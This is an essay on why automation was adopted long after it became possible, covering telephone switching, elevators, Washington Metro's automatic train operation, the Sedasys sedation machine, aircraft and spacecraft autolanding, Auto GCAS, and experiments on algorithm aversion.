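A new company also had no manual system to replace, so the theory of complementarity predicts that it would automate sooner. That fits the order in which companies adopted the machine. But only about 300,000 subscribers had automatic service in 1910, roughly a tenth of the independents' telephones. Most companies without an old system still chose operators, which suggests that AT&T's existing arrangements were only part of the obstacle to automation.

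Price thinks AT&T changed its mind mainly because wages rose during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross found that cities where more young women had jobs did not automate sooner, so a local shortage of workers does not seem to have mattered much. A national rise in wages could still have influenced when AT&T began automating, because it would have affected every city. But headquarters had already recommended automation in 1917, before the steep postwar increase.

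### Why small exchanges waited longest

AT&T automated large cities first. Cities that got their first dial exchange in 1921–25 had averaged about 117,000 adults in 1910. The average was 44,000 for cities that got one in 1926–30, 18,000 for 1931–35, and 9,000 for 1936–40. Cities still without dial in 1940 had averaged 4,000. By then, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the sample had at least some automatic service, compared with 7% of those ranked below 500th.

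Feigenbaum and Gross explain this pattern by the number of possible connections between subscribers. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about Q²/2. If automation reduces the cost of serving each one from c to c′, it saves about (c − c′)Q²/2. An exchange with a tenth as many subscribers therefore saves about a hundredth as much. If automation saved $200,000 a year at an exchange with 20,000 subscribers, it would save about $2,000 at one with 2,000. If the equipment cost the smaller exchange $10,000 a year, the company would wait until the equipment became much cheaper or the town grew.

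The formula probably exaggerates the difference, because people do not call everyone they could. Between 1902 and 1917, before AT&T had any dial telephones, the number of telephones in the country grew almost fivefold and the number of calls slightly more than fourfold. Employees per million calls fell from 15.5 to 12.0. National figures could mask rising costs in the largest cities, but these give no sign that the industry's work was growing with the square of its size. Larger cities would still have gained more from automation under a formula that rose less steeply with size.

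The Depression slowed installation, and wartime limits on copper almost stopped it, but neither lasted long enough to explain a delay until 1978. In 1940 more than two-fifths of Americans lived in rural areas, and many of their exchanges were too small for an automatic switch to pay for itself, so leaving them manual was sensible by the second test. Automation is unlikely to have been urgent on Catalina, which had about 2,000 residents when its operators left.

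Since AT&T was a regulated monopoly, its timetable may be a poor guide to other companies. Regulators limited its return on capital, which might have weakened its incentive to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that the rules encouraged automation instead, because AT&T could cite its investment in new equipment when it asked for higher rates. Newspapers did report rate increases for that reason. The effect of weak competition is harder to judge. Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to replace its manual exchanges, and Australia from 1912 to 1991, so the American delay was not unusual. But state postal organizations ran the service in both countries, so none of the three cases shows how quickly competing companies would have automated.

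### The elevator strike

The story told about elevators is simpler: the public was afraid of the machine. *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Henn's piece for American public radio, presents it as a lesson for self-driving cars. In this account, engineers created a driverless elevator in 1900, but people hated it. In 1945, a strike by New York's elevator operators led building owners to demand a change, and the industry won riders over with reassuring advertisements, recorded voices and a red stop button.

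The broadcast included comments from Lee Gray, an architectural historian whose research supports a different explanation. In *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, Gray describes how the early push-button elevator answered one call at a time, so nobody else could summon it while a passenger was using it. Riders had to open and close the doors themselves, and the car could stop level with a floor only if it traveled fairly slowly. These limits were acceptable in a private house or a small apartment building, but not in an office tower during the morning rush.

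Elevator World reports that in 1925 engineers at Otis, the leading manufacturer, applied for patents on a better system, including a version with no operator. Its "collective control" stored several calls and picked up everyone going in the same direction. In the version with no operator, riders still had to work the doors, and busy buildings did not usually install it. Otis sold those buildings a version that stopped automatically but needed an operator to close the doors and start the car.

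Large buildings also needed someone to coordinate the cars. In an interview in *What Elevators Teach Us About Technology, Design, and Human Behavior* (Goldstein, 2024), Gray explained that an employee called a starter told the operators when to leave, much as a dispatcher directs taxis. A 40-story building might have 20 elevators, and Gray said that operators stayed until the 1950s because no machine could manage this traffic reliably.

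Otis installed its first Autotronic system in Dallas in 1950. It soon put another in New Orleans, where a car on the top floor started down whenever one left the ground floor, according to the Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011). Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that its electronic controls made self-service practical in busy offices for the first time. A new system cost only 2.5% more than one with operators. But Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes a patent application from May 1950 in which an Otis construction supervisor called operatorless elevators "not practical" for office buildings with heavy traffic.

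For busy offices, the capability became available around 1950, half a century later than the radio account implies. Apartment buildings are a better place to look for available automation that went unused. In 1927 an Otis representative estimated that two elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year. Collective control could have saved most of that. But Gray doesn't say how many apartment owners kept operators anyway, so we don't know how often they passed up the saving.

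The timing of the other events is also wrong. In the radio report, Gray's story about riders who stepped into an elevator and straight back out is set in the years after 1900. In the 2024 interview, Gray told the same story about Lever House, a 1950s New York office tower, and added that people got used to the elevators quickly. Manufacturers were also reassuring the public before the strike. Elevator World reports that an Otis brochure for home elevators from January 1902 showed a little girl on tiptoe pressing a button.

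The strike began on September 24, 1945, when 11,000 elevator operators and maintenance workers walked out of 975 Manhattan office buildings, according to the Timaru Herald's *Liftmen Strike* (1945). The union's own account, SEIU 32BJ's *Our History*, says the strike lasted six days and kept about 1.5 million people from work. Some of them stayed away because they would not cross a picket line, so automatic elevators would not have brought everyone back.

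In March 1936 a strike by New York's building workers stopped elevators for 15 days, as Time later recalled, but owners of busy buildings did not then switch to automatic elevators. They had no suitable system to buy, and cheap labor during the Depression also gave them less reason to want one. The 1945 strike may have made owners more interested when a suitable system appeared five years later, but it cannot have been enough by itself. Its settlement included a ten-year peace agreement that reduced the threat of another strike. Miller (2026), in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*, also concludes that the 1945 strike did not close the gap between the first elevator that could run itself and the first office tower to use one.

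### New York's operators after 1950

Fear did have some effect once the machines were good enough. In 1954 the New Yorker reported that the public was still "leery" of self-service elevators. Owners of many new buildings were installing automatic cars but planned to employ operators until tenants felt comfortable pressing the buttons themselves. These owners had bought the machines but were not yet making full use of them. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes the article and describes the recorded voices that Westinghouse and Otis introduced in 1954 and 1955 to help riders adjust. The article was partly comic, though, and relied partly on owners' beliefs about what tenants feared.

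The number of elevator operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in November 1963, according to a union president quoted in Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963). This drop of 71%, or about 9% a year, suggests that any general reluctance among riders was too weak to stop a rapid change. By 1963 some women were refusing to enter empty elevators, but because they feared being alone with a stranger, not because they feared the machinery.

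The Empire State Building switched to automatic elevators later than most new towers. At the end of 1963 it still had 100 operators for 74 elevators. Its owners planned to install 58 automatic elevators by the end of 1965 for $2 million, or about $34,500 each. They expected to recover the money within five years by dismissing 65 operators, which implies a saving of roughly $6,000 a year per job. Automatic elevators added little to the cost of a new building, but the Empire State's owners had to replace equipment that still worked. This alone could account for several years of delay, even if no tenants were afraid of automatic elevators.

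All of this rests on little data. The two totals are round numbers from a union leader with an interest in drawing attention to lost jobs, and they don't show what happened between 1950 and 1963. Yearly figures for several cities would show whether New York automated faster after its strike than cities without one. The engineering history can disprove the claim that a suitable machine sat unused for 50 years, but without those figures we can't tell how much fear or the strike changed the pace after 1950.

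### Tasks that other work depends on

Feigenbaum and Gross distinguish automating an isolated task from automating one that interacts with many others. A washing machine replaces hand washing without much else having to change. Barcode scanners replaced some of a cashier's work, but stores also needed inventory software, and their suppliers had to print codes on the packaging. When the US tax agency began processing returns by computer in the 1960s, it had to create a new system for identifying taxpayers and move work from local branches to central offices.

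The history of elevators also shows that the same task can be isolated in one building and connected to other work in another. Driving the only elevator in a house affects nobody else's work, and a machine could do it by about 1900. In a tower, each car's movements have to fit in with those of the others, so a demonstration in a house was weak evidence that the machine was ready for a tower.

Adoption also depends on whether a machine can take over the work connected to a task as well as the task itself. Autotronic coordinated the elevator cars, and tenants only had to learn to press a button. AT&T's switches, however, could not issue directories or teach people to dial. The Empire State Building could replace its operators a few elevators at a time, but a town could not change to dial until its subscribers had new telephones.

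## Case reports from aviation, railways, medicine and spaceflight

AT&T and New York's landlords mostly needed only to convince themselves that a machine would be profitable. A subway, a hospital or an airline also needs approval from a safety regulator, and often cooperation from the professionals whose work the machine would take over. A regulator that refuses usually has to publish its reasons, so these cases are easier to check.

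### Washington's Metro

The Washington Metro opened in 1976 with computers driving its trains while operators watched from the cab. The federal accident report, NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), describes a control system with three parts. Automatic train protection detected the trains and kept them apart by sending each one a maximum speed. Automatic train supervision handled routes and timetables. Automatic train operation (ATO) started each train, held its speed and stopped it at the platform.

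On June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train running under automatic train operation (ATO) hit a stopped train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train. Metro's track is divided into short electrical sections, each with a circuit that detects whether a train is on it. The circuit under the stopped train had failed to detect nearly every train for five days, because a stray signal in its equipment looked like the normal signal for empty track. The protection system therefore sent the moving train a speed command of 55 mph. Its operator pulled the emergency brake, but the investigators concluded that the stopped train came into full view too late for the operator to prevent the collision.

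The fault was in train detection rather than automatic driving. The stopped train's operator was driving by hand, and the NTSB found that the track circuit would have missed the train in either mode. An operator driving the following train by hand would have received the same 55 mph limit. The investigators noted that people come to trust an automatic system that has always worked, so a person at the controls might conceivably have approached more cautiously. But switching off automatic train operation (ATO) left the faulty circuits in place.

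Metro switched off automatic train operation within a day. Greater Greater Washington's *While still working on train automation, Metro makes moves* reports that the general manager called this a precaution until investigators knew more. That was sensible while nobody knew what had failed. Keeping it off became much harder to justify after the NTSB published its findings in July 2010, and harder still after Metro had replaced all its track circuits, a change reported in Washington Examiner's *Metro seeks to bring automatic operation back for Red Line*.

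The shutdown lasted mainly because Metro had other problems. Metro began trying to restore ATO in 2014 and ran it on the Red Line for a few months in 2015, then turned it off. After a passenger's death and two derailments, the agency concentrated on repairing its track, and in 2017 it said it had "more pressing concerns". Meanwhile, many operators who had used ATO stopped driving trains, the signal departments struggled to fill jobs, and Metro adopted new rules for protecting track workers that conflicted with automatic driving. In 2021 the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), the subway's regulator, found that Metro had not begun the required safety certification and that departments seemed unaware of each other's work. K, the one-time cost of reorganizing in the earlier formula, grew every year that ATO stayed off.

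Restoring ATO also meant correcting a mistake that WMSC (2025) traces to 1986, when Metro lowered its top speed to 59 mph and relied on the supervision system to enforce the limit. That system was not fail-safe, so a fault could leave it in a dangerous state. A train operator died in a collision in 1996 as a result, and the NTSB told Metro to stop using the system to regulate speed. WMSC would not certify ATO until the fail-safe protection system set the limits. Metro therefore had to return to its original top speed of 75 mph and check that its trains could run safely at that speed. It also had to rewrite its rules, retrain its operators and run tests at night. ATO returned to the Red Line on December 15, 2024, fifteen and a half years after the 2009 crash.

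ATO then had trouble stopping trains in the right place. By March 15, 2025, Red Line trains under ATO had missed their stopping point at a platform 199 times. WMATA's *Automatic Train Operations Update* (2025), a presentation by the agency that runs Metro, reports that 99.97% of automatic stops were accurate, but human operators did better. The presentation gives 674,249 automatic stops in the first 16 weeks and about 1.15 million stops a month across the whole system. If the stops were evenly spread over time, ATO overran about once in 2,300 stops in its first month, while operators driving by hand overran about once in 42,000. By early April ATO had improved to about once in 9,700, still roughly four times the human rate. The operator of the stopped train in 2009 had often broken the rules by refusing to use ATO because he doubted that it would stop in the right place, which was a reasonable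 worry.

WMATA's main safety argument was that ATO prevents trains from running red signals. The agency counted no such incidents on the Red Line under ATO and three on the manually driven lines. However, the other lines made about five times as many stops, so at the human rate the Red Line would have had only about 0.6 incidents, and a better than even chance of having none, even if ATO made no difference. The evidence later became stronger. Railway Age's *WMATA Restores ATO to All Lines* quotes the agency as saying that no train under ATO had run a red signal since ATO returned to the Red Line.

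In April 2025 the commission refused to let Metro extend ATO to other lines. Metro objected that it knew of no comparable agency that counted overruns as safety events. According to WMSC's *Meeting Minutes for 5 13 2025* (2025), the commission was concerned that a train that overshot a platform could hit people working on the track. It asked for a detailed analysis of the overruns, a software check on the newer cars, and proof that Metro was disabling a button that canceled station stops. Metro supplied what the commission needed, and WMSC's *Meeting Minutes for 6 10 2025* (2025) records that on May 20 the commission agreed to ATO on two more lines. All the lines had ATO again by June.

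The regulator's refusal therefore caused a delay of about six weeks. Its earlier reviews may have added some months, but the regulator only gained federal certification in 2019, so it cannot have caused the delay in the first nine years after the NTSB's findings. WMATA expected ATO on all lines to save about $7 million a year. At that rate, the delay from mid-2010 to the end of 2024 cost roughly $100 million, before subtracting whatever it would have cost to restore ATO earlier.

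Metro's next step would put more jobs at risk. In April 2026 its board approved a $913 million plan for the Red Line, with new signals and platform barriers (FOX 5 DC, *WMATA board approves plan aimed at automating trains*). WTOP's *Metro board to vote on plan to fully automate Red Line* (2026) reports that trains might eventually run without operators, which worries the operators' union. WMATA (2026) told its board in July that a panel of outside experts had backed the strategy of aiming for the highest grade of automation. The Red Line plan may test how far a union can delay automation, which the return of automatic train operation (ATO) did not do because it kept an operator in every cab.

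### The Sedasys sedation machine

The Sedasys machine gave patients the sedative propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. Ethicon, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, designed it so that a gastroenterologist's team could use propofol without an anesthesiologist in the room. Under the drug's label, only people trained in general anesthesia should give it, because a dose slightly too large can stop a patient's breathing. The usual alternative to propofol was milder sedatives, given by a nurse under the gastroenterologist's direction.

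Sedasys automated only part of an anesthesiologist's job. The machine measured oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, and prompted the patient to squeeze a handset to check that he or she could still respond. If oxygen or breathing fell too low, it reduced or stopped the drug. A clinician still chose the dose rate and could add more. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013), the US regulator's account of its review, reports that in the main trial clinicians gave at least one extra dose in 77% of the colonoscopies that used Sedasys.

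In May 2009 an expert panel voted 8–2 that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should approve Sedasys with conditions. The FDA rejected it in 2010. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, which had spoken against the machine at the panel's meeting, supported the rejection. *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device*, in Becker's Hospital Review, lists among the society's objections a lack of safety data and the machine's inability to prevent or manage loss of consciousness.

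The FDA's own objections were similar. The agency doubted that Ethicon's training would prepare people without anesthesia training to handle patients who became more deeply sedated than their doctors intended, as some had in the trial. The trial supported this concern, so the similarity doesn't show that the society had captured the regulator. Patients on Sedasys had better oxygen levels during colonoscopies and recovered faster than patients on the milder drugs, but more of them became too deeply sedated. The trial also did not compare Sedasys with an anesthesiologist giving propofol, the service it was supposed to replace.

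Johnson & Johnson appealed through a procedure that The Gray Sheet's *J&J's Computer-Assisted Sedation System Gets FDA Panel Nod* describes as rarely used. The FDA approved the sedation machine on May 3, 2013, four years after the panel's vote, once an outside body had developed a new training program. The FDA required an anesthesia professional to be immediately available whenever anyone used the machine. Two further studies might have persuaded the agency to drop that requirement.

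Not all anesthesiologists opposed Sedasys. The International Society of Anaesthetic Pharmacologists wrote the training program, and the FDA noted that heads of anesthesia departments supported its content. *Computer-Assisted Personalized Sedation (CAPS)*, by the anesthesiologist Egan, treats the machine as a disruptive innovation and part of a broader trend toward more sophisticated sedation by other professions.

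Sedasys sold badly. Only four hospitals were using it by mid-2015, according to Gizmodo Australia, although Medtech Insight's *Ethicon Gains PMA For SEDASYS; Opens New Opportunity In GI Medicine* had put the potential American market at 15 million procedures. In May 2015 Ethicon began a recall because cleaning methods not specified in its instructions were damaging the control unit's plastic, according to ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS*. Johnson & Johnson withdrew the product in March 2016. The company said it wanted to concentrate on other devices, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*.

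Engadget's *J&J's anesthesia-bot loses against its human counterparts* (2016) reports that Sedasys could cut the cost of sedation from $2,000 per procedure to between $150 and $200. Across 15 million procedures, that would save about $27 billion a year. This total is implausible because many patients were already having milder sedation without an anesthesiologist, and for them the machine was an extra cost. Anesthesiologists who did attend usually billed the insurer separately, so a clinic could pay for the machine while the insurer kept the savings.

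The FDA's restriction reduced the savings further. Suppose an anesthesiologist's time costs $2,000 per procedure and the machine costs $175. If the anesthesiologist stands by for only one room, Sedasys raises the total to $2,175. If the anesthesiologist covers four rooms, the cost falls to $675 per procedure. The restriction would have hurt a small clinic much more than a large hospital that already had anesthesiologists in the building. *SEDASYS®, airway, oxygenation, and ventilation* (Goudra, Singh and Chandrasekhara, 2014) warned that the machine might even increase costs, and said that these procedures often need deep sedation, which Sedasys was not supposed to provide.

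Becker's ASC Review's *J&J drops Sedasys automated sedation system* describes "tremendous pushback" from anesthesiologists. This opposition may have lengthened the FDA's review and made hospitals reluctant to buy the machine. But even large hospitals, which could have met the FDA's condition cheaply, mostly did not buy it. Either weak economics or the influence of the hospitals' own anesthesiologists could explain this, and sales figures alone are not enough to tell which. The economic explanation is stronger, because it would have applied even if every anesthesiologist had been neutral. Sedasys had not been shown to do the whole job, and the hospitals and clinics that would have paid for it often had little to gain.

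### Automatic landing

Airliners have landed automatically with passengers on board since June 1965, when a British European Airways Trident did so at London's Heathrow. The airline wanted to keep flying in fog, and in the early 1970s British regulators cleared the Trident to land in very poor visibility.

Certification covers the aircraft, the runway and the crew. The FAA's advisory circular on low-visibility landings, AC 120-28D (1999), allows at most a one-in-a-million chance of touching down less than 200 feet past the start of the runway, and the same chance of touching down more than 2,700 feet past it. The manufacturer shows compliance by simulating many landings in varied winds, then checks the simulation against real flights. For landings in the worst visibility, the equipment generally has to be "fail-operational", or able to complete the landing after any single failure in the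 last part of the approach.

An automatic landing depends on a precise radio beam, and controllers have to keep aircraft and vehicles away from the antennas that transmit it. They do this in fog, when they also space arrivals farther apart, but usually not in clear weather. In November 2011, a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 made an automatic landing at Munich while visibility was good enough for normal operations. A departing aircraft disturbed the beam, and the 777 ran off the side of the runway. Nobody was hurt.

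Patrick Smith, an airline pilot who writes about flying, puts the share of automatic landings at under 1%. The share is low mostly because pilots usually have good reasons to land manually. An automatic landing in clear weather saves no wages, since both pilots are on board anyway. It can also reduce the number of aircraft a runway handles and deprive pilots of practice, and the wind can exceed the equipment's limits on days when a pilot could land safely. Airlines do use automatic landing in thick fog, when the equipment can land and a pilot cannot, so its share of all landings makes it look far less successful than it is.

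### Flying with fewer pilots

Removing a pilot would save wages on every flight, so the incentive is much larger. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly the cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, an arrangement known as extended minimum crew operations. A later step would be to have only one pilot on board.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study both ideas. The study, which EASA published in 2025, found that nobody could yet show that a lone pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two in today's cockpits. The pilot at the controls might fall ill or fall asleep without anyone noticing, and the resting pilot would need time to wake up fully before taking over. A lone pilot would also have nobody to catch mistakes, and would sometimes have to leave the controls to use the toilet. EASA decided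 not to go ahead with lone-pilot cruising on current aircraft and turned to studying how better cockpit technology could improve safety with two pilots.

In February 2024, the first officer of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet, and the Airbus A321 flew for about ten minutes with nobody in control. The autopilot kept the aircraft steady but could not have dealt with an emergency. The flight landed safely because there was a second pilot to return to the cockpit.

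Pilots' unions, which have jobs to protect, campaigned against the proposal, but EASA's reasons hold regardless of the unions' interests because the existing safety standard is so hard to match. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. To show with 95% confidence that a new arrangement was at least that safe, using flight records alone, airlines would need about 17 million flights without a fatal accident. No regulator would allow that many flights before seeing evidence of safety, so approval has to rest on simulation, partial trials and an argument about each way the arrangement could fail.

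This obstacle could hold back a machine that was safer than a second pilot, but doubts about the machine's reliability would still be reasonable given the available evidence. A delay of this kind should end when someone designs a cockpit that can detect a pilot's incapacity and land the aircraft without help. Small aircraft already have part of this. In 2020 the FAA certified Garmin's Autoland, which a passenger can start with a button if the pilot collapses. It chooses an airport, radios controllers with recorded voice messages and lands. But it is for emergencies, when a crash is otherwise likely, so the standard it has to beat is far lower than the one set by two healthy airline pilots.

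### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they black out in a hard turn or lose track of which way is up. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prevents this. It continually compares the aircraft's path with a digital map of the terrain and calculates the last moment when a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. If the pilot has not acted by then, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and returns control.

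Engineers first tested the idea on a modified F-16 in the 1980s. In 1998, American and Swedish teams demonstrated a version much like the one eventually adopted. The US Air Force did not begin fielding it on ordinary F-16s until late 2014, 16 years after that demonstration.

Pilots mainly feared that the system would take control at the wrong moment, such as during a low-level attack. Swihart and colleagues (2011), who developed and tested the system, ranked "do no harm" and "do not impede" above avoiding collisions in their requirements. The system therefore had to wait until a competent pilot would already have pulled up, which required better maps and more precise calculations. Money was the other obstacle. The project gained momentum after 2003, when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld ordered the services to halve their accident rates and a new Pentagon safety council looked for technology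 that would help. The final round of flight tests, which NASA supported, ended in 2010.

By spring 2019, when Auto GCAS won the Collier Trophy, an American aviation award, the Air Force credited it with saving eight pilots and seven F-16s, or about 1.8 pilots a year over four and a half years. If the Air Force had spent six years turning the 1998 demonstration into a product and fielded it in 2004, ten more years of use at the same rate would have saved about 18 pilots and 16 aircraft. Seven incidents are a small sample, so the range for aircraft is about 6 to 32.

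The estimate could be wrong in other ways. Some of the eight pilots might have recovered on their own or ejected. Many older F-16s had analog flight controls that could not run the software. An early version with more false alarms might have led pilots to switch it off, or caused an accident. But the F-16 fleet was larger in the 2000s, so there would have been more accidents to prevent. Even if the true figure is half the estimate, this is the clearest case here of a delay that led to deaths.

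The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is the best evidence that pilots will accept a machine that takes the controls from them. Like the automatic modes of air defense systems, it acts when a person has no time left to act or cannot act at all. The Air Force put it on the F-35 in 2019, years earlier than planned, because of its record on the F-16.

### Landing on the Moon and returning from orbit

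The Apollo lunar module could in principle land itself, but all six commanders who landed on the Moon took over for the last few hundred feet. In *Digital Apollo* (2008), the historian David Mindell explains that "manual" control was heavily automated. The commander moved a hand controller to adjust the craft's attitude and rate of descent, and the computer calculated how to fire the thrusters and throttle the engine.

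Astronauts also had a practical reason to take over from the computer. It tracked the craft's position but could not detect hazards on the ground. On Apollo 11 it was heading for a crater surrounded by boulders, and Neil Armstrong flew on to find a smoother spot. Robotic landers had already reached the Moon, but only five of the seven American Surveyors succeeded. Mindell shows that astronauts' identity as pilots influenced the design of the spacecraft, but even an astronaut with no professional pride would have had good reason to choose the landing site by eye.

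The Space Shuttle had an automatic landing mode from the start, yet a pilot flew the final moments of all 133 successful landings. On the third mission, in 1982, the autopilot flew much of the final approach before the commander, Jack Lousma, took over. The nose rose again after touchdown and then came down hard. A pilot who takes over that late has little time to get a feel for the aircraft, so partial automation may have been riskier than either a fully automatic or a fully manual landing. NASA planned to test a fully automatic landing on a December 1992 mission but canceled the test.

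The Shuttle had no engines for a second landing attempt, so one mistake could have killed the crew. Testing an automatic landing would have added risk and brought almost no benefit, because the crew would have included trained pilots anyway. The exception would have been missions so long that weightlessness left the pilots too weak to land. The *Columbia* accident in 2003 gave NASA a reason to land a Shuttle without a crew. If a Shuttle was too damaged to bring people home, the crew could stay on the space station while the empty orbiter tried to land by itself. From 2006, Shuttles carried a cable that would let controllers on the ground lower the landing gear and operate other switches that normally needed a crew member.

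The Soviet shuttle, Buran, landed without a crew on its only spaceflight, on November 15, 1988. It orbited the Earth twice and touched down in a strong crosswind within a few meters of the runway's centerline. The flight showed that 1980s technology could land a shuttle automatically. It didn't show how reliably, since a shuttle that crashed half the time would have had an even chance of landing safely. The Soviets also faced a different decision, because they wanted to test a new spacecraft without risking cosmonauts, so it had to land itself. The US Air Force made the same choice for its small uncrewed spaceplane, the X-37B, which has landed automatically since 2010.

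### Where liability appears in the record

Liability is not among the official reasons described here, though it is an obvious explanation for the caution. Metro described its shutdown as a safety precaution. The FDA objected to deep sedation and untested training, and EASA objected to the loss of a second pilot. Lawyers may have influenced these decisions in private, but that is an assumption.

Fear of liability could have made decision-makers cautious, but these cases don't establish that it kept automation from being used. Families of the people who died at Fort Totten sued Metro and its equipment suppliers, but over a crash caused by faulty train detection. US aviation rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft whether or not the autopilot is flying, and airlines use automatic landing in fog under that same rule. A gastroenterologist using Sedasys might have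 feared a malpractice suit after an overdose, but Sedasys had too few users to show what courts would have done. Military aviation gives some evidence against liability as a general explanation. Since a Supreme Court decision in 1950, American service members have generally been unable to sue the government over injuries arising from their service, yet Auto GCAS still took 16 years to enter service.

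Metro may show blame asymmetry. It suspended automatic driving within a day of one crash, but manual driving continued after operators driving by hand ran red signals at least six times in 2024. The commission investigated each of those incidents. However, the crash killed nine people and the red-signal incidents did not, so the comparison suggests but does not prove a double standard.

The table gives the lag for each capability from its demonstration or suspension, along with the brake, or other obstacle, that best explains it.

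| Capability | Lag | Main obstacle | What released it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic driving, Washington Metro | 15.5 years from shutdown to lasting return on the first line | Other priorities, lost skills and poor coordination | New effort by management, followed by safety certification |
| Sedasys | 4 years from panel vote to approval; never in wide use | Deep sedation, limits on use and weak savings | Training and a standby requirement won approval; nothing rescued sales |
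| Automatic airliner landing | About 7 years from first passenger landing to use in dense fog; still under 1% of landings | Little benefit in clear weather | Fog |
| One pilot in the cruise | Not approved | No proof that it would be as safe as two pilots | Nothing yet |
| Auto GCAS | 16 years from the 1998 demonstration to fielding | Funding and fear of interference with pilots | Pentagon drive to reduce accidents, and better software |
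| Automatic Moon landing, Apollo | Never used for a touchdown | Computer could not see boulders | Nothing during the program |
| Automatic landing, Shuttle | Never used for a touchdown in 30 years | Little benefit with pilots on board, and risk to the crew in testing | Planned for emergencies from 2006, with no crew on board |
| Automatic landing, Buran | None; used on its first spaceflight | None | No crew on board |

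## Experiments and surveys on reluctance to hand over decisions

Official records rarely show whether people distrusted a machine more than its performance deserved or feared being blamed for its mistakes. Psychologists can test for the first by asking people to choose between a machine and a human forecaster when the researchers already know how accurate each is. They can test for the second by describing an accident and asking who was at fault.

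### Abandoning the better forecaster

Since the 1950s, researchers have found that simple statistical formulas usually predict better than human experts, and that experts often refuse to use them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested one possible reason, that people give up on a formula after seeing it make mistakes.

In their first study, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information. Participants chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10. Before choosing, one randomly selected group saw the model's results in 15 practice cases, another saw its own results, a third saw both, and a fourth had no practice.

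The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants', missing by about 23 percentiles on average compared with about 27. But people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it. The published test statistics imply that the share choosing the model was up to 41 percentage points lower among people who had seen both sets of results than among people who had not seen the model's results. Three later studies, with 410, 1,036 and 354 participants, repeated the comparison and found gaps of at most 13, 16 and 24 points, respectively.

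The two smallest gaps came from a task in which people's forecasts had nearly twice the error of the model's. A large enough advantage in accuracy may therefore overcome much of the aversion, but these two studies also differed from the others in using online volunteers and asking them to bet on a single forecast. In the smaller study, the gap was no longer statistically significant among people who had seen the model outperform them.

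Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, since its forecasts were often far off. But participants applied a double standard, because seeing the model's errors lowered their confidence in it in all four studies, while seeing the larger human errors lowered their confidence in the human in only one. In the first study, the mistake of betting on oneself cost participants only 40 cents on average.

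### Keeping a little control

The same researchers later found that people accept an imperfect model much more readily if they can change its answers. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, offered 288 people a model that predicted high school students' math scores, and told them its average error. When they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, 32% chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it, and on average they moved the forecasts by less than 5 percentiles. In a further experiment, the amount of change allowed made little difference to how many people chose the model.

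In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025), Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues repeated the test with 280 people who predicted hourly bicycle rentals. Letting people make limited changes raised the share who chose the model from 51% to 74%. Showing people how the model worked raised it only from 60% to 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

However, people's changes usually made the forecasts worse. The model was off by about 80 bicycles on average. The group that had to use its forecasts unchanged or not at all was off by 128, and the group that could make limited changes was off by 110. Allowing changes therefore removed about 40% of the error above the model's own, mainly because more people chose to use the model. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025), a meta-analysis of 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion, found a modest average effect of 0.23.

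These results suggest that keeping a human in the loop can make a machine acceptable even when the human doesn't improve its output. An organization might then start using the machine sooner but take longer to let it work alone.

### People who prefer the algorithm

Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, and let them revise their guesses. Some people read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others read that it came from people in an earlier study.

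The researchers measured the weight each participant gave to the advice by dividing the change in the guess by the distance between the first guess and the advice. For example, someone who guessed 143 pounds, received advice of 163, and moved to 152 gave the advice a weight of 45%, or 9 of the 20 pounds. The average weight was 45% for advice labeled as coming from an algorithm and 30% for advice labeled as coming from other people. Similar differences appeared when people predicted the popularity of songs and whether two strangers would find each other attractive. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

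But people can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still rely on it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm combined 314 people's estimates, and the human adviser was one of those 314. The researchers judged that participants should have adopted the algorithm's answer outright and moved halfway toward the person's. Participants moved 34% of the way toward the algorithm's answer and 24% of the way toward the person's.

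### Errors, expertise and the kind of task

The two sets of results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Participants in the *Algorithm appreciation* experiments had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. People in the aversion experiments who had not seen the model perform also tended to prefer it or be indifferent. Buyers who have read only a product's description may therefore be more enthusiastic than staff who have seen it make mistakes.

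People also overrate their own judgment. When Logg and colleagues reused one of the 2015 forecasting tasks, 88% of participants chose the algorithm's forecasts over another participant's, but only 66% chose them over their own. This matters when an organization asks its experts to evaluate a machine that would replace their judgment.

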